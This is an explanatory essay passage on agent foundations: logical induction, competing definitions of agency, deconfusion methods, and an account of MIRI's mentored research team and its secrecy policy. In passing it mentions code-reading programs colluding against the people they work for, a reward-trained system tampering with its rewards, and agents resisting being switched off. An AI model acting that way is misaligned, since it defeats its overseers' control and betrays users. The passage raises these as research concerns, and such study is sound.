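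The definition of an efficient trader is also somewhat flexible. Garrabrant and colleagues chose programs whose running time grows like a power of n, partly for mathematical convenience. A stricter limit would make the reasoners faster, but they would detect fewer patterns.

Logical induction is therefore a case where a question has several right answers, although they all agree in the limit about anything the axioms prove or refute. Ordinary probability theory also allows people to start with different probabilities, but it requires each person's probabilities to be consistent with one another at any given time. A logical inductor may assign probability 1 to both a statement and its negation on day 23.

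Soares values such theories mainly as evidence that somebody has become less confused. He says that logical induction is "not a full answer" to how probabilistic reasoning about mathematics works, but that it feels like "an interesting hint". The hint is about which standard a reasoner should meet. Ramsey and de Finetti's bookmaker could use any mathematical fact, so nobody with limited time to think could be safe from him. Logical induction replaces him with efficient traders, who also have limits, and a reasoner can learn to withstand all of them.

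### What it can't do

The algorithm is too slow to use in practice. To keep a trader within its budget, the algorithm as described checks every relevant way of labelling the traded sentences true or false. Fifty sentences can have about a quadrillion labellings, and the algorithm has to do this for many traders before it starts searching for prices. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can run but resembles many practical methods that combine the advice of several experts.

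The theorems also don't specify how long learning will take, and no general rule could. Suppose a program could give a deadline by which the price of any sentence would come within a chosen distance of $1, if the sentence were a theorem. We could then search for a proof of any sentence while checking whether its price had missed a deadline. If the sentence were a theorem, we would eventually find a proof, and otherwise its price would stay some distance below $1 and eventually miss a deadline. This would be a mechanical test for provability, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 to be impossible for systems like arithmetic.

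A logical inductor also can't decide what to think about, and we can't tell it to concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It isn't known to provide the counterfactuals about mathematics that functional decision theory (FDT) needs. If you had asked a mathematician in 1993 what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, they might have mentioned a strange kind of elliptic curve. Now that Andrew Wiles has proved the theorem, logic alone allows any answer. A logical inductor might have reasonable views about such questions before it sees a proof, but Garrabrant and colleagues could not guarantee this.

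### Later work

Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer extended the approach to decisions in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). Their agent faces an endless series of choices. It has hypotheses instead of traders, and each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent has to keep testing every efficient hypothesis and follow those whose recommendations yield the promised reward. Oesterheld and his co-authors prove that such an agent learns to value a bet on hard-to-predict digits of pi at its average payout. This partly connects logical uncertainty with choice, though again the guarantees concern the long run.

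*Math for AI safety* applies logical induction to programs that can read each other's code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. A version with limited time either finds a proof or stops, and it can't use partial progress toward a proof. A logical inductor could assign a probability to the opponent's cooperation and revise it as more theorems are proved. *Math for AI safety* also warns that programs that can predict each other this well might collude against the people they work for.

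*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) addresses a similar problem without using a market. It considers statements about the predictor's own probabilities, such as "the predictor's probability of rain lies between 20% and 40%". Such a statement is either true or false once we fix the question and the training data, but a predictor with limited computing power may still be unsure of it. The paper assumes that the predictor's probabilities are very likely to be within some margin of the ideal ones. If the margin is 5 percentage points and the ideal probability of rain is 30%, the predictor's own probability will very likely fall within the stated range. Unlike the logical induction criterion, this assumption limits the likely error of a predictor at a particular stage, but only if somebody can establish the margin.

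Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu also wanted an account that applies to individual statements. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), they studied the rough arguments mathematicians use when they have no proof. For example, a number near x is prime about one time in ln x. If we treat the primality of n and n + 2 as roughly independent, we should expect infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, as the twin prime conjecture claims. Such an argument gives a definite estimate, which a new argument can revise. Christiano, Neyman and Xu looked for a general procedure for turning such arguments into estimates, but left this as an open problem.

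## What counts as an agent

Decision theory is about how an agent should choose, and logical induction is about what it should believe, but neither explains which things are agents. A chess program seems to be trying to win, whereas a falling rock doesn't seem to be trying to reach the ground. Yet both are physical objects that obey the laws of physics, so it is hard to say what the program has that the rock lacks. Researchers have proposed many answers but haven't settled on one.

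Most definitions of an agent start from goal-directedness, a tendency to bring about a particular result in a range of circumstances. They disagree about what else an agent needs, and about whether goal-directedness is a property of the system or of someone's description of it. In 1995 the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings distinguished a weak notion of an agent from a stronger one. An agent in the weak sense acts autonomously, communicates with other agents, responds to its surroundings and takes the initiative. The stronger notion adds states such as belief, intention and obligation. Wooldridge and Jennings also noted that there was no single accepted definition. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) makes the same complaint.

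We can compare the definitions by applying them to the same four things: a rock, a thermostat, a chess program and a company.

### Agents as a way of predicting

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested looking at how we predict a thing's behaviour. We take the physical stance when we predict its behaviour from the laws of physics. We take the intentional stance when we treat the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and work out what such an agent would do. Nobody could predict a chess program's next move by following the voltages in its chip, but a good player can often predict it by asking which move would help the program win. For Dennett, to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that the intentional stance reliably predicts. Saying that a rock wants to stay where it is gives us no predictions we didn't already have.

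*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns the two stances into a calculation. It calls a system a device if we describe it by how it reacts to inputs, and an agent if we describe it by what it is trying to achieve. We can describe anything either way, so the paper compares how well the two descriptions work. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, contains a neural network that can play well by reacting to each position without looking ahead. Describing that network as a device takes a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" is short.

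Their observer starts with even odds and then computes

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D).

A is the probability of the behaviour under all the observer's agent models taken together, and D is its probability under all the device models taken together. Each agent model describes a system that has a goal and usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it, but sometimes makes a mistake.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device models could react only to what was directly in front of the triangle and to its last move. Each agent model could aim for one balloon. The odds below follow from their results.

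| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| ran in circles for 25 steps | device | over 200 million to 1 |
| went straight to the magenta balloon | agent | about 900 to 1 |
| took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, instead of 36 | agent | almost 100,000 to 1 |
| moved at random for 100 steps | device | about 12 to 1 |

The slow route still counts as an agent's path because the blue balloon was hard to reach, which made up for the detours. The calculation shows only which kind of description fits the path better, given the observer's models. It can't identify what caused the movement, because an experimenter could steer the triangle along any path.

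The choice of models can reverse the result. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. When the agent models had a fixed goal, the odds favoured the device description by about a trillion to one. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the goal to change occasionally, the odds favoured the agent description by hundreds of trillions to one.

The observer's computing power matters too. With unlimited time, an observer could use device models that contain a general-purpose planner. Describing an agent as a device would then take only a fixed number of extra symbols, however complicated its behaviour. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest penalising device models for long computations. Nearly everything might then look like an agent, because the planning in agent models isn't penalised, so the researchers also suggest an extra penalty on complicated goals.

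One objection to saying that a stone "wants to reach the ground" is that this doesn't explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola. A commenter on the LessWrong post *We are confused about agency* asks how we could rule out that physics itself is an agent that minimises action, a quantity physicists calculate for each possible path. Roughly speaking, a thrown stone takes the path with the least action between its starting point and its end point, so the goal of minimising action predicts the parabola. Whether the stone counts as an agent may therefore depend on whether the observer thought of that goal.

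### Agents as things that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent roughly as something that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. Researchers who use causal models to study the safety of machine learning systems often assume which parts of the model are agents. If they assume wrongly, their safety analysis may be wrong too. The paper uses its definition to derive an algorithm that looks for agents in data.

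Suppose somebody rewires a heater so that switching it on cools the room. The thermostat will still switch the heater on whenever the room is cold, making it colder. Since the thermostat doesn't adapt, it isn't an agent on this definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat and its designers together do adapt.

Suppose the rules of chess change so that knights move like bishops. A program that searches through possible positions will choose different moves once it has the new rules. A neural network with fixed weights will keep proposing moves that suited the old rules, though training under the new rules would have given it different weights. If the two programs had played identical moves until then, an observer who saw only the moves would have had no reason to classify them differently. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing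 Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) raises a related objection to judging agency by outward behaviour alone, since behaviour then becomes the mark of agency by default even though it can mislead us about what is happening inside.

A company passes the causal test easily. If advertising began to drive customers away, most companies would stop advertising.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) points out that the algorithm in *Discovering Agents* takes account of how a system came about, and offers a definition of an agent that doesn't. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent has incomplete information about the state of the world. Under this definition, a machine counts as an agent if we can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about such a problem and its behavior as a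 solution. Two identical thermostats would therefore get the same verdict even if engineers designed one and the other formed by accident. But we can also interpret a machine with no outputs as influencing the world, so an "action" under this definition may have no real effects.

### Six definitions and four systems

Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow argued in 1943 that a system is goal-directed if it senses the gap between its current state and a target and acts to reduce that gap. A thermostat meets this definition. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) objects that feedback doesn't explain how one of several possible targets comes to matter, or whether the right response is to act, ask a question or wait.

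*A Matter of Time* (2026) bases its account of goal-directedness on living things. An organism can break down, so some events preserve it and others destroy it. Something is goal-directed if it tends to maintain or restore the conditions it needs to survive. A thermostat doesn't qualify because someone else chose its target and it doesn't need a warm room to go on existing. Agency in the paper's strong sense also requires the system to anticipate what will happen.

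*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) instead aims to describe the general-purpose AI systems that now carry out long tasks. It defines agency as persistent, goal-directed computation that works out its own courses of action with limited resources, in an incompletely specified environment that includes people. A chess program does not meet this definition because the rules of chess completely specify its environment.

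| Definition | Rock | Thermostat | Chess program | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance | no | barely | yes | yes |
| Agent or device | device | nearly a tie | agent | probably agent |
| Would adapt to different effects | no | only with its designers | yes if it searches, no if its weights are fixed | yes |
| Feedback towards a target | no | yes | loosely, yes | yes |
| Maintains itself | no | no | no | perhaps |
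| Open-ended computation | no | no | no | doesn't apply |

Orseau and colleagues discuss the rock and the thermostat, but most of the other verdicts come from applying a definition to something its proponents may not have had in mind. All six definitions exclude the rock, at least if we set aside the least-action trick, but they disagree about every other case.

### Where the agent ends

David Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that a system is or isn't an agent only relative to a reference frame, a set of arbitrary commitments that an observer makes before applying any test. In their view, no definition alone can settle whether a system is an agent. They consider four properties that people usually require of an agent and argue that each depends on the frame.

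One of these properties is individuality. Before we can ask whether something is an agent, we have to decide where it ends and its surroundings begin, and usually several boundaries are plausible. This explains the conflicting answers about the thermostat. The box on the wall doesn't adapt to the rewired heater, but a system that includes the engineers does.

Another condition for agency is being the source of one's own actions. Abel and colleagues think that whether a system meets this condition depends on which variables we put in the causal model. A model of a company might contain a variable for company policy, which responds to prices and determines what the factories make. A more detailed model might replace this variable with the decisions of a thousand employees. The company appears as an agent in the first model but may not in the second, though both models could be accurate.

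In the discussion under *We are confused about agency*, one commenter claims that separation between things exists only in how we frame our observations, and that people become confused about agents when they look for it in the world itself. Another replies that a chair and the floor under it are made of molecules, and the bonds within the chair are far stronger than the few between chair and floor. Any sufficiently detailed description has to include this difference, whatever words it uses. Similarly, far more information flows within each commenter's brain than between the two. The first commenter answers that we know about bonds and brains only through models too. The same is true of everything else we know, so this doesn't show that agents are less real than chairs.

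Frame-dependence therefore doesn't make all frames equally good. Speed also depends on a frame, but physicists aren't confused about it, because they can convert a measurement made in one frame into what an observer in another would measure. Abel's view would be more informative if someone found similar conversion rules for agency. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is more pessimistic, concluding that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure because it indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. It recommends simulating how goal-directed behaviour emerges among many interacting parts.

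Companies raise a further problem, because their parts are agents. Suppose a company's three directors rank options A, B and C the way the three voters did in the example about majorities. By majority vote, the company will swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B, and end up where it started. The company's preferences are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. One speaker in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* concludes that, in general, groups of agents don't usually act like an agent. The other replies that sufficiently competent members wouldn't pass up certain gains. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle question the assumption behind much of this debate that agency is purely a property of an individual.

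### Definitions with a purpose

In 2021 Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, proposed an account of deconfusion that makes the disagreement in the table less worrying. He describes deconfusion as reducing a subject to ideas we understand better, with an application in mind. The application can be anything, including curiosity, but it determines what counts as success. Deconfusion aims to find the version of an idea that helps with the application rather than the idea's essence.

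Different applications may therefore call for different definitions of "agent". The intentional stance works very well for playing against a chess program. It is less helpful to an engineer who has blocked one of a system's routes to a goal and wants to know whether the system will look for another. She needs to know how the system responds when its actions have different effects, and Kenton and colleagues define agents in terms of that response. A judge deciding whether a company is liable for an accident may need a third definition.

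Shimi also lists ways of being confused. People may contradict themselves, or have more intuitions about a subject than they can reconcile. They may keep changing what they mean by a word without noticing. For example, someone might call a thermostat an agent to show that agency doesn't require a mind, and then worry that agents tend to resist being switched off. Two people may also argue without ever finding the source of their disagreement. Shimi distinguishes these from the confusion of a student who hasn't read the textbook.

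He calls the end product of deconfusion a handle. A handle can be a formal definition, a list of examples, or even a story, as long as it is enough for the application. When several handles depend on the same missing ideas, researchers have to build a language, meaning a set of basic concepts for constructing definitions. They can sometimes avoid this by translating the problem into the terms of a better-understood field.

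This resembles conceptual engineering, which Chalmers defines in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?* as designing, implementing and evaluating concepts. Shimi preferred to avoid the name because he thought it covered making handles but not building languages or translating, and that few people would call storytelling engineering. Alignment researchers also already used "deconfusion", and the name "conceptual engineering" carried baggage from philosophers' debates. Chalmers's definition weakens the first reason, since it includes designing new concepts as well as repairing old ones. Philosophers in this tradition have also disagreed about its purpose. According to the philosopher Amie Thomasson, Carnap wanted concepts that help scientists state general laws, while Peter Strawson thought philosophical illumination required something else.

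### Formalising too early

Shimi came to deconfusion from theoretical computer science, where a proof either works or doesn't. In *Traps of Formalization in Deconfusion*, he warns people with similar backgrounds against rushing to write down a mathematical definition and then studying the definition instead of the idea. He had done this himself in a published formal treatment of goal-directedness, and John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, pointed out that it didn't capture the intended idea. Shimi had also argued in a post that he could clarify goal-directedness without looking closely at applications, but later decided he was wrong.

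A second trap is judging a definition by the standards of pure mathematics. Shimi thinks most successful deconfusion uses fairly basic tools, such as graphs and probability distributions, so an impressive formalism is not a sign of progress. Elegance is welcome, but a definition that drops an important detail to achieve it is at best a simplified model. A definition also doesn't need to be as general as possible if people will only use it in a few settings. By contrast, Shimi thinks people from philosophy and most social sciences should try more mathematical models.

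Wentworth recommends formalising a concept for one application at a time. According to a comment explaining this approach, a good result usually takes at least three applications, as different from each other as possible. The researcher carries whatever proves important in one case over to the others, then tries to unify them. If this works, "agent" may have one right definition, but repeated failure would be some evidence that the word covers several different things.

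### Builder and Breaker

It isn't always obvious which words need this treatment. Abram Demski, in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, suggests finding out with a game that Paul Christiano and his colleagues used in a report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know. Builder proposes a plan and argues that it is safe, using the fewest and most plausible assumptions possible. Breaker looks for a counterexample, which may show that an assumption could easily be false or that the plan could end badly even if every assumption were true. Builder then repairs the argument or tries a different plan.

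Suppose Builder proposes building only devices and never agents, assuming that something that merely reacts to inputs can't pursue a goal. Breaker can point to AlphaGo's network, which merely reacts and still beats people at Go. Builder then has to explain what "agent" means in a way that accounts for the network. Demski says words like "agent", "optimization", "values" and "beliefs" keep coming up in this way, and confusion about them seems to be holding up progress.

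Demski uses the game to correct a common misreading. Suppose people train an AI system by rewarding it for good behaviour. The rewards are consistent with both a system that wants to behave well and one that wants the rewards and would tamper with them if it could. Demski reads this point as a move by Breaker, which shows only that the rewards don't rule out tampering, though readers often take it as a prediction that the system will tamper. Breaker could object just as well to a plan that depended on the system tampering.

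In the original version, Breaker may use any counterexample, however improbable. Demski notes that people might think this worst-case reasoning is unsuitable for deconfusion, because deconfusion should come before robust engineering. He answers that Builder can argue for a probabilistic conclusion instead. An unlikely counterexample then weakens the argument only a little, unless it suggests many similar ones that together are too likely to ignore.

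A commenter objected that players tend to accept one speculative danger after another until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". In their example, researchers take a system that has learned by imitating people and reward it for approaching diamonds. Breaker says that the system may learn to want the reward. The commenter conjectures that the system won't yet model its own training in detail, so the first rewards may teach it to want diamonds, which it already has a concept of, and keep it from developing a desire for reward. This could be wrong, but experiments could test it. Players who abandon simple reward training because of the counterexample would give up what the commenter considers one of the most promising solutions. The commenter would rather they ask which training conditions would make the counterexample true.

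Demski replies that Builder is free to make this argument. He compares the game to a search in which people can return to options that looked poor at first. He suspects that the commenter has found a flaw in how he plays rather than in the rules. His reply is fair, but people who use a method need to know how it tends to go wrong. The same danger applies to definitions. The stone that minimises action is a clever counterexample to the comparison of agents and devices, but dropping the comparison for that reason alone would be a mistake if it works well on the systems we care about.

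### Is "confused" the right word?

Agent foundations researchers commonly say "We are confused about agency", often as a reason to delay building advanced AI. *We are confused about agency* argues, with about 65% confidence, that this claim is false. Being confused suggests lacking the right concepts, but statistics, economics, game theory and AI research already share powerful ones, such as probability. The post compares agency to life. Organisms have much in common, including evolution by natural selection and, in most cases, DNA, but they also rely on many different mechanisms. Agency may be similarly intricate without being confusing. The post also suggests that people repeat the phrase partly to show which group they belong to.

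It recommends naming narrower confusions that matter for safety. For example, nobody quite knows what it would mean for a powerful learning system to store its knowledge in a form people could read, or for one system to reliably let another correct it.

A critic replied that the saying doesn't mean researchers have no paradigm. They have expected utility theory, in which an agent assigns a number to each outcome and chooses the act with the highest average. The critic thinks this paradigm has anomalies and limitations that point to a much better one, and that researchers should follow the clearest anomalies instead of the ones that seem most useful. Physicists before Einstein had many successful equations involving space and time, but they were still confused about both. Possible anomalies are easy to find. Emmy, the agent who is smaller than her world, can't store the complete descriptions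 the standard theory gives her, and no assignment of numbers to outcomes fits a company whose directors vote in a circle.

The post's author answered that expected utility works well for ideal agents, and that there is no reason to expect an equally elegant theory of agents with limited computing power. The author also thought AI safety was more like landing on the moon than inventing relativity, because it has a specific goal. Another commenter thought AI safety was only at the stage of the rocket equation, the early formula relating a rocket's fuel to its change in speed, and that a good theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of ideal agents as the limits disappear. The author replied that this describes what such a theory would be like but doesn't show that one exists.

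Another critic accepted the comparison with life but drew the opposite conclusion. After Carl Linnaeus classified plants and animals in the eighteenth century, a biologist could have thought that the field had the concepts it needed, without suspecting that it lacked anything like Darwin's theory. The author's side has shown that researchers have useful concepts, but Linnaeus's successors also had useful concepts, so this doesn't rule out a missing theory.

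Much of the disagreement over the word disappears once people say what they mean. The author agrees that "we are confused about AI alignment" and that important concepts are missing. The remaining disagreement is a practical one about whether researchers can work directly on trust and correction or must first understand minds in general. Kwa had doubts about pursuing such general questions. The critic who discussed biology thinks researchers have little choice but to pursue them, because a mind that can rewrite itself may discard whatever part they have studied. The author thinks it is often easier to design one thing that works predictably than to understand every possible thing of that kind, just as people can write programs they can verify without being able to verify arbitrary ones.

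A related dispute is whether agency is a natural kind, a category that exists in nature and not only in our classifications. A commenter on *Agency is not a natural kind* objects that if a natural kind is just a useful concept in our best science, agency may qualify just as much as many concepts in biology do. The commenter adds that showing that few things maximise utility would not rule agency out, because there are other concepts of an agent.

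Logical induction is a small test of whether elegant theories of limited agents are possible. It recovers ordinary probability theory in the limit, as the commenter who mentioned the rocket equation would hope. But it hardly constrains a reasoner on any particular day, roughly as the post's author would expect.

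## A year of deconfusion research at MIRI, and the dispute over its value

MIRI chose to start by trying to understand minds in general. In the research update where he defined deconfusion, Nate Soares argued that stating a problem precisely is half the work of solving it, and that nobody could yet do this for the alignment problem. His puzzle about the chessboard and the forest spirits illustrated the difficulty. If "reasoning about the real world" has no clear meaning, researchers can't say which systems they need to worry about.

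Soares thought the history of debates about AI risk showed the value of clearer concepts. In 1998, people who later became serious thinkers on the subject still said things that now sound confused, such as that the economy is already superintelligent. By 2018, a fourteen-year-old could avoid such confusions by reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Soares believed scientists began to take the risk seriously only after the main people warning about it had become less confused, because scientists can tell when somebody's concepts are incoherent. That may be part of the explanation, but machine learning also improved enormously over those years, which would have made the subject more pressing however well anyone explained it.

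Soares considered the research urgent because people can build a mind without understanding how minds work. Evolution produced human brains without any such understanding, and humans ended up wanting things that merely correlated with passing on their genes, which is why they now eat ice cream and use birth control. He feared that researchers who reached powerful AI by trial and error would likewise produce systems with goals nobody had intended.

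He also concluded from the example of Faraday and Maxwell that small communities often clear up a confusion, and that their ideas spread quickly once the concepts are coherent. He therefore saw little reason for MIRI to spend time persuading the wider field. From 2017, alongside its work on agent foundations, MIRI added projects in which engineers wrote software to test the researchers' intuitions. The most ambitious aim was to replace gradient descent, the method that trains a neural network by adjusting its numbers in many small steps. Soares thought that systems trained by gradient descent would be too opaque to align.

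### Keeping the research private

In 2018 MIRI also decided to keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. One worry was that a better understanding of minds might help people build powerful AI sooner. Soares used two comparisons to explain why this is hard to predict. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so that the square root of 2 comes out as "between 1.414 and 1.415". It keeps track of errors but doesn't make computers faster, so publishing a discovery like that would be safe. Researchers relied on probability theory, however, to develop programs that recognise pictures of cats, even though the theory can't do this by itself. A new idea about alignment might resemble either one, and it could take years to find out which.

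The policy was also meant to help researchers think. Soares reports that he and others had been shying away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet checked, and that they thought more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing they said would be repeated outside. He saw little loss in keeping half-formed thoughts private, comparing them to Faraday's notebooks, which most scientists could ignore while they waited for Maxwell's equations.

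That comparison partly counts against secrecy. Maxwell was not a member of Faraday's laboratory, and he could find the equations because he had read Faraday's work. Soares did expect secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, get criticism from outsiders, and show donors that its work deserved support.

### The team Soares mentored

Vivek Hebbar, Peter Barnett and Thomas Kwa began working together in September 2022. James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen joined around January 2023 from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Jeremy Gillen joined in May. They talked to Soares for about four hours a day during one week in every six. Kwa, who cut his hours to a quarter after March, thinks short weekly meetings would have given them better feedback, but Soares said that would be more demanding for him.

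The team's aim changed during the year. In the dialogue by Bird Concept and colleagues, Kwa says they set out to characterise the "sharp left turn", Soares's name for a stage at which an AI system's abilities carry over to new situations but its alignment doesn't. Barnett recalls that they first looked for ways this would break other people's alignment proposals, and then tried to understand Soares's view of the problem. That led them to study cognition, especially idealised versions of how a mind pursues goals. Soares later seemed to think this had been the purpose from the start, but Barnett remembers it differently. Around June 2023 Barnett felt they finally understood what Soares wanted from them, but it was "too little, too late".

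None of the four members who gave their views claimed much progress on alignment. Kwa was "pretty underwhelmed" by the output, though he had learned to think more concretely about cognition. Gillen called the project a failure by the standard of solving any part of alignment, but said he had learned more in six months than in any other part of his life. Barnett's view fell somewhere between theirs. Hebbar was still somewhat excited about a direction he had started in June, and said he would not have found it without Soares.

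### Why it didn't produce more

Kwa blames a lack of concrete problems. The team would typically examine an idea for a few days to a few months, find that it was intractable or irrelevant, and drop it. He feels they learned very little from these failures. He argues that someone practising a skill should probably pick tasks they can complete at least half the time, and the team's tasks were much harder than that. Nobody on the team had much research experience, and Kwa thinks the subject requires more of it than most.

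Gillen found the complaint odd, because turning a vague confusion into a concrete problem was much of the skill they were there to learn. He thinks they succeeded at this quite often, though most directions led nowhere useful. Hebbar also had a problem that seemed concrete enough to work on. He suggested that a problem nobody has formalised depends on a particular intuition, so one person can understand it well enough to make progress but be unable to convey it to others. This would explain why members of one team disagreed about whether they had any problems to solve. It also fits what Soares says about Faraday's notebooks.

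Secrecy made feedback scarcer. Soares kept most of his own detailed ideas from the team because he thought they were too close to insights about building powerful AI. The team's purpose was to absorb his way of thinking, so members found it hard to tell which of their own ideas they were free to share, and mostly shared none. Gillen thought the restrictions were basically reasonable. Late in the project, the team talked to Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, who pointed out many problems. Kwa says he would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier.

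Kwa later made a very rough estimate of the danger they had been guarding against. He gave a 15% chance that Soares's way of thinking was useful for building powerful AI. If it was, he put the chance of it spreading to the wider field at 15% if they were careful and 50% if they talked to many people without publishing. The overall risk was therefore about 2% in the first case and 8% in the second. At the time of the research, he would have put the chance of usefulness at 45%, which would triple the risk. Whether that justified the secrecy depends on how much harm the spread would have done and how likely the team was to succeed with more help.

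Soares replied after skimming parts of the dialogue. He said that Hebbar had asked him to mentor the group, and that he had been happy to provide money but reluctant to give much attention. They settled on occasional meetings, a compromise neither liked. By his account, some of what looks like bad planning was a known limitation from the start. He added that his own hopes were not driving the project.

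He also remembered the dispute about concrete problems differently. Kwa had asked him which other research he would approve of, and they had come up with two ideas, one of which was to study how language models imitate a style of writing. Kwa worked on these ideas on and off for months, then learned that Soares had never been very excited about them. Soares recalled that Kwa kept asking how he could learn abstract skills by studying the insides of a small language model. Soares had answered that he didn't see how, but that Kwa should try it if he felt he could learn something. He said that if he had known how to solve alignment with experiments of that kind, he would have been doing them. In a separate comment he said that the team's promises of confidentiality came from Hebbar's judgement and not from him, though he may not have made this clear to everyone.

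### An agent that couldn't plan to look

Gillen gave an example of the work at its best. He wanted the simplest possible model of an agent that learns more accurate beliefs without changing what its goal means. If an agent wants diamonds and then learns chemistry, its picture of the world changes a great deal, but its old concept of "diamond" still has to refer to the right thing in the new picture.

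In Solomonoff's theory of prediction, each hypothesis is a separate, complete model of the world, so a goal stated in terms of one has no obvious meaning in another. Gillen therefore gave his agent a Bayes net, which is a set of variables with arrows showing the direct dependencies between them. Because two Bayes nets can share variables, the agent could replace its account of how diamonds form with a more detailed one and keep the variable for how many diamonds it has. Gillen says this protects the goal only some of the time.

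Barnett then pointed out that the agent didn't seem able to plan to gather evidence. For example, suppose a diamond worth 100 is equally likely to be in the left or right box, and the agent may open only one. It can first pay 1 to weigh the boxes and learn which holds the diamond.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| open the left box | 50 |
| weigh the boxes, then open the left one | 49 |
| weigh the boxes, then open whichever one the agent now thinks holds the diamond | 99 |

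An agent that considers only fixed sequences of acts will compare the first two plans and never use the scales. To consider the third plan, it must foresee that weighing will change its beliefs and that it will then choose a box based on its new beliefs. Its model of the world must therefore include its own later planning. Gillen's team ran into this problem as soon as they tried to repair the agent.

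With one weighing, the agent could avoid the difficulty by listing every rule for responding to the result. With more observations, this soon becomes impossible. Ten yes-or-no observations can produce 1,024 records, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ rules that assign one of two boxes to each record. The agent therefore needs a way to judge how well its later planning will go without doing all of it now. Researchers call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who held that we can't predict in detail what someone smarter than us will do. The agent will know more later than it does now, so it has to trust conclusions it hasn't yet reached. Logical induction is relevant because it assigns probabilities to the results of unfinished calculations.

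Gillen says this gave him much more respect for MIRI's earlier work on both subjects, because his team had accidentally discovered the reasons for it. They fixed some of the agent's faults but left many others. Most of the faults had seemed minor until he built a version small enough to work through on paper. The hardest part was building one that still captured the original intuition.

The example supports Gillen's claim that they could find concrete problems, since "this agent will never use the scales" is a specific defect. But by his own account it led to no insights that were new to other people. MIRI had already been studying Vingean reflection for years. The team became less confused in Soares's sense, because they worked out for themselves why the topic is studied, but the field as a whole did not.

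### Working out what people want

Kwa's contrasting example, the attempt at the Center for Human-Compatible AI to infer people's values from their behaviour, was a case of inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives a reward function, which gives each outcome a number, and learns behaviour that earns a high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover the reward function from behaviour. Theorems suggested that this was impossible, and a small example shows why.

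Suppose that Maya always chooses tea when somebody offers her tea or coffee. At least three descriptions fit.

| Description of Maya | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| rational, with reward R | 3 | 1 | takes the option with the higher reward |
| perverse, with reward −R | −3 | −1 | takes the option with the lower reward |
| indifferent to reward | 0 | 0 | takes tea out of habit |

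Watching her for longer doesn't help. If she also chooses cake over biscuits, we can give cake a higher reward in the first description, a lower one in the second, and add another habit to the third. The first two descriptions will predict the same result for every choice she could make, because reversing the rewards and reversing the way she chooses cancel out.

The perverse description is only slightly more complicated, with one extra minus sign in each place. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that a preference for simple descriptions is not enough to pick out the right one.

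People manage anyway because they assume that other people's choices tend to serve their preferences. Researchers often write this assumption as

P(choice) ∝ e^(β × reward),

where β measures how reliably someone picks what she prefers. If β is 1, Maya chooses tea over coffee 88% of the time. Changing the signs of β and of all the rewards leaves every probability the same, so no amount of behaviour can show that β is positive. The observer has to assume it. Orseau and colleagues built a similar assumption into their agent models.

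So "What does Maya want?" has many right answers if we use only her behaviour, and far fewer once we add the assumption. The theorems are about the first case and everyday experience is about the second, so the two intuitions no longer conflict. Researchers can then ask ordinary questions, such as what kinds of mistakes people make and how badly a wrong assumption about those mistakes would distort the estimate of what they want. These questions are still hard, because people don't always choose what they prefer, and the formula treats their mistakes as random when many are systematic.

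Kwa says of this move to ordinary computer science, "At MIRI we never got there." He guesses that the Berkeley researchers had a simpler problem. That seems likely, because they started with two unusually clear intuitions, while Soares's team had to find its intuitions first. One of the Berkeley intuitions was already a theorem, and anybody could check the other by watching a friend order a drink.

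### Theory or data first?

Kwa came to doubt that early-stage deconfusion deserves much investment. He thought people might get much better at it, but that it mattered more whether a lack of deconfusion was holding alignment research back. He considered progress in agent foundations too slow to help and thought researchers might learn more by examining existing AI systems. Neuroscientists had told him that a scanner able to measure individual neurons would help their field more than a theoretical breakthrough would. Researchers can already measure individual neurons in artificial neural networks.

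Kwa gave two examples from the history of science. In the 1940s and 1950s, many people tried to work out the basic principles of life by reasoning. John von Neumann designed an abstract machine that could copy itself and concluded that organisms must pass on hereditary information in digital form so that errors could be corrected, but he got no further. Rosalind Franklin, James Watson and Francis Crick found the structure of DNA using X-ray images. Kwa also thought that physicists would have discovered relativity easily if they had been able to see clocks drifting on GPS satellites and galaxies bending light.

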